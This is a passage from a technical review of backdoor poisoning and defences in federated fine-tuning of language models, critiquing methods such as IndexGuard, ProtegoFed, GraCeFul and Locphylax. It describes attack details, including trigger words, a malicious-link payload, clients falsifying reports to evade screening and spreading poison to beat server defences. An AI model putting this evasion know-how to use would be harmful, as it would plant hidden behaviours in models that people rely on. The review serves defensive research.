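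The noise terms make the condition too strict to guarantee anything at this scale. A report counts as changed in δ_B even if only one of its 229,376 positions is different. The last parameter on the list and the first one left off it will have moved by almost the same amount, so noise will nearly always swap a few positions and δ_B will be close to 1. The right side is then greater than 1, which the left side can never exceed. But swapping a few positions would hardly affect the overlap, so the condition still helps explain why the method can work.

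The explanation holds only if the attackers plant the same backdoor and honest clients are less alike than the attackers. As with FedGraph, a few honest hospitals with very similar patients could look like a coordinated attack. Dogani and colleagues focus on shared triggers because these spread fastest. In a test with three attackers among ten clients and a poison rate of 10%, the attack success rate rose from 17% after the first round to nearly 99% by the ninth. A later section covers their variant for mixed triggers.

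### Results with a shared trigger

The main experiments used 30 clients, of which 6 were malicious and poisoned 5% of their data. The honest data was quite uneven (Dirichlet parameter 0.3). Four attacks made the model misclassify news articles (AG News) or film reviews (SST-2). Their triggers were a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a biblical style. In two further datasets, a word or a sentence in an instruction triggered toxic answers.

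The AUC in the results is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest client. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Accuracy is the percentage of clients that the server classified correctly.

| Trigger | AG News: accuracy, AUC | SST-2: accuracy, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 100, 1.000 | 100, 1.000 |
| Rare word | 98.2, 0.996 | 99.6, 0.996 |
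| Sentence structure | 99.3, 0.998 | 100, 1.000 |
| Biblical style | 100, 1.000 | 99.3, 0.982 |

On both instruction datasets, accuracy was 100% and AUC was 1.000. These results cover structural and stylistic triggers, which the FedGraph experiments did not. Accuracy was lowest for a rare-word trigger, so the triggers that are hardest to notice in the text were not the hardest to detect in the reports.

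When most clients are honest, accuracy can be high even if the server misses many of the attackers. Accepting every client would give 80% accuracy here. At 98.2% accuracy, the server makes about one mistake in every two screenings of 30 clients. If every mistake were a missed attacker, the server would detect 91% of attackers. The AUC measures only how well the clients are ranked, so it cannot show whether the cutoff is in the right place.

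Performance declined slowly under harder conditions. For the rare word on AG News, accuracy fell to 97.2% when the Dirichlet parameter was 0.1, and to 95.4% in a federation of 100 clients. However, it is not always clear which set-up produced which numbers. Dogani and colleagues report identical AG News results, down to the standard deviations, for federations of 20, 25 and 30 clients, which separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce.

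In full training runs, the attack success rate reached about 100% without a defence and stayed low with IndexGuard. IndexGuard also reduced accuracy on clean inputs, from 92.1% to 89.5% for BERT on SST-2 and from 69.0% to 65.1% for Llama 2 on AG News. Dogani and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the rejected clients' data, which is plausible because 95% of each attacker's examples were clean and the server excluded those too.

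### What labelled attacks add

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a supervised classifier on labelled adapters, usually working with 250 clean and 250 backdoored ones for each model and attack. For Llama 2, the classifier's input is the full change to the query and value matrices, which is more than a billion numbers per adapter. In the main tests, its accuracy was between 98% and 100% when it was trained and tested on the same kind of attack.

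Dogani and colleagues find IndexGuard and PEFTGuard almost equal, but each method was tested differently, so the results don't show that they would do equally well on the same test. On AG News, IndexGuard scored 100% for the fixed sentence, against 98.3% for PEFTGuard, while PEFTGuard scored 100% for the rare word, against 98.2% for IndexGuard. The PEFTGuard figures come from Sun and colleagues' published results. Their test used adapters of rank 256, half of them backdoored and none from a federation, whereas the IndexGuard test used adapters of rank 8.

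The main benefit of training on labelled adapters is that PEFTGuard can classify an adapter without comparing it with others. It could in principle catch a lone attacker, a malicious majority or several attackers with different triggers, if each backdoor resembles something in its training data. This would be especially useful in a federation of three laboratories, where comparisons between clients reveal little. However, PEFTGuard needs access to the adapter's weights, which secure aggregation hides, and a separate classifier for each adapter shape.

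Its results on unfamiliar attacks were much weaker. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on one of the four AG News attacks and tested them on the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The exception was a classifier trained on the sentence-structure attack, which recognised the biblical-style attack with 95% accuracy. Training on two attacks did not help much. Training on three attacks with a modified method, and averaging three classifiers, raised accuracy on the fourth attack to between 90% and 95%.

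Some classifiers with low accuracy still ranked adapters well. One trained on the fixed-sentence attack had an accuracy of 64% on the biblical-style attack but an AUC of 0.965. It mostly gave backdoored adapters higher scores than clean ones, but its cutoff was in the wrong place, and moving it would require labelled examples of the new attack. All four attacks used the same dataset, model and target label, so these tests changed only the trigger. An attack with a new target behaviour could be harder to detect.

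IndexGuard therefore has an advantage against new kinds of trigger, since it was close to perfect on all four without training on any of them. The advantage is slightly smaller for the fixed sentence, because Dogani and colleagues tested different size limits on that attack and kept the one that worked best. IndexGuard also relies on attackers resembling one another and reporting their positions truthfully.

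### Clients that lie about their positions

The basic protocol does not verify that a client's report matches its update. An attacker can train a poisoned adapter, send the server a harmless-looking list of positions, and submit the poisoned update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Dogani and colleagues tested attackers who mixed positions from a clean adapter with positions from their poisoned one. The first column below is the share of positions that came from the poisoned adapter, counting only those on which the two lists differed. The second column is the attack success rate without a defence, apparently after ten rounds.

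| Share of poisoned positions | Attack success, no defence | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.1% | 0.55 | 71.2% |
| 20% | 58.3% | 0.66 | 75.8% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 0.69 | 77.7% |
| 40% | 66.5% | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| 50% | 82.4% | 1.00 | 100% |

An AUC of 0.55 is barely better than guessing. If the test used the standard federation of 30 clients, 6 of them attackers, the first three accuracy figures are also below the 80% the server would get by accepting every client.

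Dogani and colleagues interpret these numbers as a trade-off between looking harmless and having a strong backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with the attack they describe. The false report changes only the information the server uses for screening, so it should not affect how well the backdoor works when there is no defence. The attackers' training must have differed between the rows in some way they do not describe. An attacker who trained at full strength and reported only clean positions would apparently not face this trade-off. Even in the most evasive case in the table, the backdoor worked more than half the time.

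### Proving that a report is true

The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The client first publishes a commitment, which fixes its parameter values without showing them. It then proves that the positions in its report are those of the K largest committed values. The server can check the proof but learns nothing else about the values.

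Dogani and colleagues built a prototype that handles 32 private numbers. Each client took about 4 seconds to produce a proof, and checking it took 0.9 seconds. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama 2 has 4,194,304 parameters, or 131,072 times as many. If proving time grew in proportion, each client would need about six days to produce a new proof for every round. This estimate is rough, because some of the 4 seconds is probably fixed overhead and better software could be much faster. But the prototype does not show that the remedy is practical for a language model.

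*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs that cover a complete LoRA fine-tuning process on models with billions of parameters, but it lists shorter proving times and lower hardware requirements as goals for future work.

The client's proof also leaves out the update that the client later submits for averaging, because it connects the report only to the sealed record. An attacker could seal a clean adapter, prove that the report about it is truthful and then submit a poisoned adapter. Preventing this would require a proof about the submitted update itself, as in the size checks that Ma and colleagues build into secure aggregation. Even then, the server would know only that the report matched the update. As Dogani and colleagues acknowledge, the proof cannot show that the client trained on clean data.

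## Removing poisoned examples from honest clients' data

FedGraph and IndexGuard accept or reject whole clients, which doesn't help when every client is honest but poisoned examples have spread through all their data. ProtegoFed instead has each client find and remove the poisoned examples in its own data before training starts.

### A little poison in every client

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs when no client is malicious. Ten honest clients fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, either Llama 2 or Vicuna, to answer trivia questions. The trigger was either a set of nonsense strings such as "cf" or the ordinary word "Firstly".

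In one of their examples of how such poison arises, a user tells ChatGPT to invite people to click a malicious link whenever a question contains "Firstly", and ChatGPT does so. A company that trains on its users' conversations could collect that exchange as training data.

When 2% of every client's data was poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. From 6% upwards, the success rate levelled off near 95%, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly. The ordinary word worked about as well as the nonsense strings. In a similar test with a different set-up, Zhao and colleagues, who designed ProtegoFed, found that the backdoor only began to appear at 2% and became pronounced at around 10%, so the threshold varies.

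The number of clients with poisoned data also matters. When one of the ten clients had a poison rate of 10% and the others had none, the attack success rate was below 1%. With four such clients, it was above 60%. Those four together held twice as much poison as ten clients with 2% each, but the attack was apparently no more successful. Spreading the poison across more clients therefore seems to help the attacker, and it also leaves the server with fewer clean clients.

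Zhao, Hu and Liu then tested defences that run on the server, including Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). If up to f of n clients may be malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it. The server uses only the update with the lowest score. If the score counted distances to all updates, attackers could send extreme updates that shift the average towards an accomplice's update and make it look central. The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three attackers among ten clients.

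Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, and they lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Both failed once more than half of the clients had poisoned data. FreqFed's largest cluster then consists of clients with poisoned data. If all ten clients have poisoned data, any update that Krum selects will help plant the backdoor.

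### Measuring the backdoor in the average

Zhao, Hu and Liu explain why the attack works by treating the backdoor as a signal that builds up when the server averages updates. Clients with different questions push the model in somewhat different directions, but the poisoned examples push it in the same direction whichever client holds them.

They estimate this direction by subtracting the average update of the clean clients from the average update of the affected clients, meaning those with poison, and scaling the result to length 1:

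v = (Δ_affected − Δ_clean) / ‖Δ_affected − Δ_clean‖

They then split the server's averaged update Δ into a part s that points along v and a remainder. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio is

BSNR = ‖s‖² / ‖Δ − s‖²

Suppose the model has two parameters, the clean clients' average update is (0, 4) and the affected clients' average is (3, 4). The backdoor direction is then (1, 0). If two of ten clients are affected, the overall average is (0.6, 4) and the ratio is 0.36/16, or about 0.02. If five are affected, the overall average is (1.5, 4) and the ratio is 2.25/16, or about 0.14.

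The ratio rises early in training because the model does not yet give the attacker's answer to triggered inputs, which produces large gradients that all affected clients share. It peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest. It then falls because a model that already gives the attacker's answer learns little more from the poisoned examples, and the affected clients' updates come to resemble those of other clients. A server that starts screening updates late may therefore detect nothing unusual, even though the backdoor is fully in place.

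The peak comes earlier when more clients are affected. Its height grows until about half of the clients are affected and then falls, though this doesn't mean that the backdoor is getting weaker. Zhao, Hu and Liu attribute the fall to the shrinking number of clean clients, whose average becomes an unreliable reference. They also describe the earlier growth as proportional to the share of affected clients, but this does not follow from the definition. In the example above, the ratio grows with the square of that share.

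Computing the ratio requires knowing which clients are affected. The experimenters knew because they planted the poison, but a real server would not, so the ratio measures the threat but cannot serve as a defence. It is also undefined when every client is affected, because there is no clean average to subtract.

### Why a backdoor should be easy to learn

ProtegoFed's premise comes from *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). "Frequency" here means how quickly a model's output changes as its input changes. Ordinary sentiment labelling has a fairly high frequency, since changing one word can turn a positive review into a negative one. A backdoor that labels every triggered review "positive" has a very low frequency, because the output stays the same whatever else the review contains. Neural networks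 tend to learn low-frequency patterns first, so they should learn the backdoor before the real task.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues studied BERT as it trained on film reviews with two triggers, a set of rare words and a fixed sentence. They used a Fourier filter to split the model's outputs into low- and high-frequency parts. For triggered reviews, the low-frequency part made up nearly the whole output throughout training, and the high-frequency share was typically about a hundred times smaller than for clean reviews. The model's error also fell sooner on triggered reviews than on clean ones.

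This result is partly due to the set-up. Every triggered review had the same label, so the model only had to learn a constant mapping, which has no high frequencies. The experiment is good evidence about backdoors with a single output but provides little about backdoors whose outputs vary.

The same paper introduced MuScleLoRA, a training method that slows the learning of low-frequency patterns and uses a few dozen examples known to be clean. It reduced the average attack success rate to below 15% on classification tasks, but was less effective when models had to write answers instead of choosing labels. When Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, tested it on questions about long passages of text, the rate stayed between 71% and 86% in five of six tests.

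### Filtering pooled data with GraCeFul

Wu, Cheng and colleagues used the premise differently. Their method, GraCeFul, looks for poisoned examples in a dataset that one organisation holds, rather than changing how the model learns. It computes the gradient of each example separately, keeping only the part for the model's final layer, which turns internal signals into a score for every possible next token. For Llama 2, this part of the gradient alone contains 131 million numbers.

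GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform to each training example's gradient, keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients and compresses them to 32 numbers. It then sorts the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one, because it assumes the attacker poisoned only a minority of the data. On pooled data, GraCeFul found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples in Llama 2's training data across four question-answering datasets and three triggers, and reduced the attack success rate to 0% in every case.

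Zhao and colleagues then divided one of these datasets, WebQA, among ten clients and had each client run GraCeFul separately. Each client had about 340 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The table compares these results with those of Wu, Cheng and colleagues on the pooled dataset.

| Model and trigger | Pooled: poison found, attack success | Ten clients: poison found, attack success |
|---|---|---|
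| Llama 2, rare words | 87%, 0% | 49%, 86% |
| Llama 2, fixed sentence | 89%, 0% | 47%, 92% |
| Vicuna, rare words | 89%, 0% | 66%, 40% |
| Vicuna, fixed sentence | 89%, 0% | 79%, 22% |

With so few examples, the clusters become unreliable. GraCeFul missed all the poisoned examples on one client and flagged many clean ones on another. It also always makes two clusters and deletes one, so it removes examples even from a clean dataset. If most of a client's examples are poisoned, it deletes the clean ones.

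### How ProtegoFed works

ProtegoFed also clusters gradients but lets clients use information from the whole federation. It runs once, before the first round of training.

1. **Gradients.** Each client computes a separate gradient for every example, using only the B matrix of the LoRA adapter in the model's last layer. At rank 4, this gives 16,384 numbers per example.
2. **Transform and map.** The client applies a discrete cosine transform to each gradient. It then uses UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a map, to reduce each gradient to two numbers.
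3. **Local clustering.** The client clusters the points in two ways, with HDBSCAN and with a hierarchical method that always makes two clusters. It keeps the result with the higher silhouette score.
4. **Centroids.** The client averages the transformed gradients in its largest cluster and sends this average, the centroid, to the server. It uses the full gradients because each client's two-dimensional map is different.
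5. **Second clustering.** The server clusters the centroids, averages those in the largest cluster and sends the result, the global centroid, to every client.
6. **Local correction.** Each client adds the global centroid to its own data as if it were another example, repeats the mapping and clustering, and keeps only the cluster that contains the global centroid.

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. If a point's average distance to its own cluster is a and its average distance to the nearest other cluster is b, its score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75, while a point equally far from both clusters scores 0. ProtegoFed averages this score over all points. If one clustering method scores below 0.2 and the other below 0.4, the client treats all its data as clean, which GraCeFul has no option to do.

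The last two steps are meant to help clients whose data is mostly poisoned. Suppose 60 of a client's 100 examples are poisoned. Its largest cluster is then the poisoned one, so the client would delete its clean data if it acted alone. But if most other clients' centroids come from clean examples, the global centroid will fall among the client's 40 clean examples when the client repeats the clustering. In a test with very uneven poison rates, ProtegoFed found only about half of the poisoned examples without these two steps and nearly all with them.

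The B matrix is the better choice because B starts at zero, so a small change to A has no effect on the output before training. The gradient for A is therefore zero for every example and can't help separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that A's random starting values distort the clustering, but their test results fit the simpler explanation. With A, ProtegoFed found 37% of the poisoned examples, but only about 8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly worse than flagging at random.

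### What the frequency transform contributes

The discrete cosine transform is meant to reveal the difference in frequency between clean and poisoned examples, but the version that Zhao and colleagues print changes only the coordinates of the gradients, not the distances or angles between them. For gradients with two entries, it turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). The gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1) are a distance of 2 apart, and so are their transformed versions, (2.83, 1.41) and (1.41, 0).

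UMAP builds its map from the distances between neighbouring points, and ProtegoFed's description includes no step that discards coefficients first. Apart from randomness in UMAP, the results should therefore be the same without the transform. GraCeFul and FreqFed differ because they keep only the low-frequency coefficients.

The word "frequency" also has two meanings here. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explicitly use it to mean how a model's output varies with its input, and this is what they measured. The cosine transform measures how the numbers in a gradient vary across the rows or columns of a matrix. A model's output can vary slowly with its input without the gradient forming a smooth pattern across the matrix.

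ProtegoFed's results therefore better support the simpler claim that the gradients of poisoned examples resemble one another and differ from those of clean examples.

### What ProtegoFed achieved

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues divided each of four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of every client's data. Each client had about 136 to 200 examples. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Each range below covers the four triggers. The last column comes from separate runs without poisoned data.

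| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GraCeFul | Attack success, ProtegoFed | Poison found by ProtegoFed | Accuracy on clean data, without and with ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21–98% | 30–80% | 0% | 92–100% | 45.86%, 45.28% |
| FreebaseQA | 48–100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 64.95%, 64.05% |
| CoQA | 97–100% | 1–94% | 0% | 100% | 73.09%, 72.29% |
| NQ | 99–100% | 1–20% | 0% | 99–100% | 74.80%, 73.95% |

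Because all 25 clients had poisoned data, defences that screen clients mostly failed. Krum and FreqFed left the attack success rate above 90% in most of the 16 combinations. GraCeFul did much better and stopped every attack on FreebaseQA, even though the data was split.

ProtegoFed's weakest result was for the word combination on WebQA, where it found 92% of the poisoned examples. About a quarter of the examples it deleted in that test were clean, and these made up roughly 3% of all the clean data. On datasets with no poison, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

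ProtegoFed also reduced the attack success rate to 0% on nine models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. On the smallest model, nearly half of the examples it deleted were clean. Clustering and correction took about 13 seconds in total, or around 1% of the training time.

The results were similar when poison rates differed widely between clients, but all the clean questions in a federation came from the same dataset, so the clients' clean data was alike. If one hospital's records covered very different illnesses from everyone else's, the global centroid might be far from most of that hospital's clean examples, and the correction step could delete them.

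A filter that finds a high share of the poison can also seem safer than it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the success of a fine-tuning attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with a poison rate of 10%, a filter that finds 99% of the poison leaves five poisoned examples. In a dataset of 500,000 with the same poison rate, it leaves 500, which might be enough for a backdoor. The datasets in the ProtegoFed experiments had at most 5,000 training examples.

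The attacks in these tests were not strictly unseen either, because Zhao and colleagues needed labelled poison to choose which part of the model to take gradients from. They compared six parts and chose the one whose gradients exposed the most poison. On WebQA, gradients from the last layer's B matrix exposed 100% of it, compared with 82% for a middle layer's and 28% for the first layer's.

### One target sentence

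The main experiments varied the trigger but not the target behaviour. Every poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by ", and click <malicious_url> for more information". Wu, Cheng and colleagues used this text too, and the answers in their datasets averaged only about five tokens. The added text is roughly a dozen tokens long, so it makes up most of a poisoned answer. A gradient combines the model's errors on all the tokens of an answer, so poisoned examples would have similar gradients largely because their answers are nearly the same. For this reason, changing the trigger from rare words to a biblical style may have made little difference to ProtegoFed.

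A defender may not need gradients to find poisoned examples whose answers repeat a fixed phrase. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses only the text of the answers. It flags answers that differ from those of a small reference model, then clusters the flagged answers by the words they contain. Against attacks that add a fixed phrase such as "Get out of my way!", the method found at least 95.9% of the poisoned examples in its main tests and wrongly flagged almost no clean ones.

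The same researchers also tested GraCeFul on pooled data with several malicious phrases. On one set of translations, it found only 49% of the poison for a word trigger and 34% for a word combination, but 98% for a sentence-structure trigger. They attribute the missed poison to its assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise. Low poison rates may also have contributed. These results make it hard to accept the claim by Wu, Cheng and colleagues that GraCeFul could in theory defend against any form of backdoor attack.

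*GradSentry*, a later method from the same university group as ProtegoFed, avoids clustering but may depend on the fixed sentence in another way. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, argue that clustering needs many examples and fails when most of them are poisoned. They instead give each example its own score, which measures how evenly its final-layer gradient is spread over different directions. With p₁ to p₁₆ as the relative strengths of the 16 strongest directions, the score is

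H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

A gradient with one dominant direction scores close to 0, and one spread evenly over all 16 directions scores 1. GradSentry deletes examples with high scores. On pooled data, it found every poisoned example at every poison rate from 1% to 90%.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues attribute the high scores to poisoned examples training the model on both the normal task and the backdoor. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. Each token in the answer adds at most one direction to the final layer's gradient. Training usually counts only errors in the answer, in which case a five-token answer has at most five directions and cannot score above log 5/log 16, or 0.58. GradSentry's default cutoff is 0.7, which corresponds to about seven equally strong directions. A short clean answer would therefore pass whatever it contained, while an answer with a dozen extra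 tokens could easily exceed the cutoff. Testing poisoned answers of normal length would show which explanation is right.

### When the output varies

In one test, Zhao and colleagues used the same trigger for four different target outputs. ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples, compared with 100% for each trigger in the main experiments on the same dataset. However, the attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without a defence. They conclude that an attacker who varies the output to avoid detection will also prevent the model from learning the backdoor.

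One failed attack only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The test gave the model four conflicting answers to the same trigger, which is unusually hard to learn. An attacker can vary the wording while keeping the behaviour consistent. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger follows them. Each request needs a different answer, but the model can still learn the backdoor from enough examples.

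Some evidence also suggests that gradients are less useful against this kind of attack. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested a highly effective backdoor in which the trigger "TY" changed the sentiment of a model's response, so the poisoned answers did not share a fixed sentence. The researchers started from a prompt that set off the backdoor and tried to trace the behaviour back to the poisoned training examples. Gradient-based methods consistently did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that used the model's internal representations found almost all of the poison. This task was easier than ProtegoFed's in one respect, since the researchers already had an example of the backdoor at work.

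Zhao and colleagues report no test of ProtegoFed against a successful backdoor with varied outputs, though they did test two groups of attackers with different triggers and outputs, which a later section covers. ProtegoFed's strong results therefore show that it can find examples that all teach the model to add the same sentence, whatever the trigger looks like, but not that it can protect against every kind of poisoned data.

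### Clients that don't cooperate

Zhao and colleagues also tested ProtegoFed with up to 40% of clients malicious. The malicious clients skipped the filtering and sent centroids made from poisoned examples to the server. The honest clients still found at least 99% of the poisoned examples in their own data, because most of the centroids the server received were sound.

The malicious clients' updates remained a problem when ProtegoFed was used alone. With 40% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was 40% with ProtegoFed alone and 0% when the server also used FreqFed. FreqFed fails on its own when most clients have poisoned data, but once the honest clients have cleaned theirs, most updates are clean and FreqFed can reject the rest.

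This combination requires a server that can read individual updates, so it would not work with ordinary secure aggregation. Even when used alone, ProtegoFed sends the server a separate centroid from each client. Zhao and colleagues point out that a centroid does not correspond to any real example, but it is an average of gradients, so it may still reveal some of the client's data.

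## Removing unknown backdoors after training

A server can also accept every update, finish training and then try to remove any backdoors from the resulting model. This approach needs no honest majority, because it doesn't matter which clients were malicious. It also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the finished model. Removal is difficult because the defender has to change the model's response to a trigger they have never seen.

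Further training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, because clean data doesn't contain the trigger and so does little to change the model's response to it. In some recent methods, the defender instead plants additional backdoors and then trains the model to stop responding to their triggers, hoping that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

### How Locphylax works

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, Locphylax. In the paper's main example, an attacker has trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to start its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, but has clean training data.

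1. **Planting.** The defender chooses two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trains the model to answer "What can I say" when either appears. The training data also includes clean prompts with normal answers.
2. **Gathering.** During the same training, an extra term in the objective pulls the model's internal representations of the two triggers together.
3. **Recovery.** The defender trains the model to give correct answers to prompts that contain the known triggers, again alongside clean prompts.

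The first two steps happen together by minimising

L = L_inj + α · L_cluster

L_inj is the model's error on the clean prompts and on both sets of triggered prompts. L_cluster measures how far the triggered prompts' final-layer hidden states (the numbers computed for the last token) lie from the centres of both trigger groups. α is a power of ten that gives the two terms a similar size; for example, if they start at 2 and 300, α is 0.01.

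After the known triggers are planted, prompts with the attacker's trigger also cluster near those with the known triggers in the final layer, though they remain scattered in a middle layer. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overwriting, with the model now answering "What can I say" to the attacker's trigger too. After recovery, it answers normally.

The clustering of hidden states in the final layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because that layer's hidden state determines the next token, so prompts that lead to the same answer should be close together there whatever the mechanism. A test on attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, is more informative. Before the defender planted its own backdoors, the attacker's backdoor depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards it depended on layer 4, as the defender's backdoors did, and disabling a single head there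 lowered its success rate by 94% on average. This suggests that the model had started to process the attacker's and defender's triggers in the same place.

### What Locphylax removed

The main tests used film reviews and three triggers: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. The table shows the average attack success rate across the three triggers, in per cent. Fine-mixing replaces some of the model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning on clean data.

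| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The average for Locphylax is 4.41%. In the abstract, Lin and colleagues describe this as an average across multiple benchmarks, but it matches the film-review results alone. The highest rate for any single combination was 9.2%, and accuracy on clean reviews did not fall. The abstract also reports an improvement of at least 28 percentage points over existing methods, but the average difference from Fine-mixing is only 14 points.

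Locphylax also worked against backdoors that attackers had planted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the human feedback used in training. In another test, the backdoored model began with a refusal and then gave a harmful answer. Locphylax cut the attack's success rate to 0% on both models, but judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only 26 prompts. With so few prompts, a true rate of up to about 11% is compatible with seeing no successes.

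Locphylax worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure, such as a request that opens with an adverb. This attack still succeeded 23% of the time on Llama 3. The results don't include a success rate without any defence, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Locphylax may mainly teach the model to ignore out-of-place text, which could explain the weaker result. Both of the defender's triggers and all three triggers in the main tests are out-of-place text, but a sentence structure is not.

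### Planting the triggers during training

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents MB-Defense, which uses a similar idea. The main difference is when the merging happens. Locphylax adds known backdoors to a model that already has an unknown one, whereas with MB-Defense, the defender adds triggers to the poisoned dataset before instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). The model then learns the attacker's backdoor and the defender's at the same time, with no extra term to pull their representations together.

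The defender uses four short triggers, such as "bb", and puts each into 1% of the training examples. Each has its own meaningless response, which for "bb" is "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". After instruction tuning, the defender trains the model further on 128 clean examples and copies of them that contain the known triggers. The objective is to minimise

L = CE(x, y) − λ · log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

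CE(x, y) is the usual error on a clean instruction x with correct answer y. x_d is the same instruction with a known trigger, and y_d is the meaningless response. π is the probability the model assigns to a response, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and λ is 0.1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the meaningless one.

Kim and Lee found that the backdoors had partly merged before this second stage. The attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's meaningless responses, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour. In the final layer, part of the change caused by one side's triggers also lay along the main directions of change caused by the other side's. This share averaged 25% for insults and 37% for refusals, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions.

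In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the data. The triggers were "cf", a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and the style of instructions rewritten by GPT-4o. On Llama 2 and Qwen3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded 36% to 96% of the time without a defence and at most 3.7% of the time with MB-Defense. Unlike Locphylax, MB-Defense reduced the success rate of the sentence-structure attack to below 2%. It also lowered the models' quality somewhat. The larger Qwen3 model followed clean instructions correctly 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model trained on unpoisoned data.

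The number of known triggers matters a great deal. This table shows the success rate of attacks that made a smaller Qwen3 model insult the user:

| Known triggers | "cf" | Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers, the model may learn a general rule to respond specially to anything odd in the input, which would make it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. A defender would struggle to notice this, because accuracy on clean instructions was similar with six triggers (65% to 69%) and with one (66% to 72%), so it would not show which attacks still worked. The right number of triggers could also differ for another model or dataset, and finding it would require labelled attacks.

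### When removing one backdoor suppresses others

Locphylax and MB-Defense both assume that training a model to ignore one trigger affects its response to others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They took six models with eight backdoors each and removed one backdoor at a time.

Each trigger was three unusual words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", for example, made the model continue in French. The other backdoors switched the output to German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and trained the model to continue them normally. This took 20 training steps, or about 200 triggered examples.

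On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it, so forgetting does not explain the result. But removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress by removing other kinds of backdoor. Doing so had little effect on them in all the models studied, and on this Llama model they still worked almost every time.

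That exception matters because many attacks use fixed outputs, such as the malicious link in the ProtegoFed experiments. It also seems to conflict with the Locphylax results, where the attacker's behaviour was often a fixed "Aha". One difference is that Locphylax first overwrites the attacker's output with a new one, whereas Bouger and colleagues only trained the model to ignore a trigger.

To explain when suppression spreads, they introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). It compares how much two removals change each component of the model, meaning each attention head and each MLP (the other main type of block in a language model). For removal i, let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average distance between component ℓ's activation before and after the removal, measured at the last token of a set of prompts D. Then

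CASDᵢⱼ(D) = Σ_ℓ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

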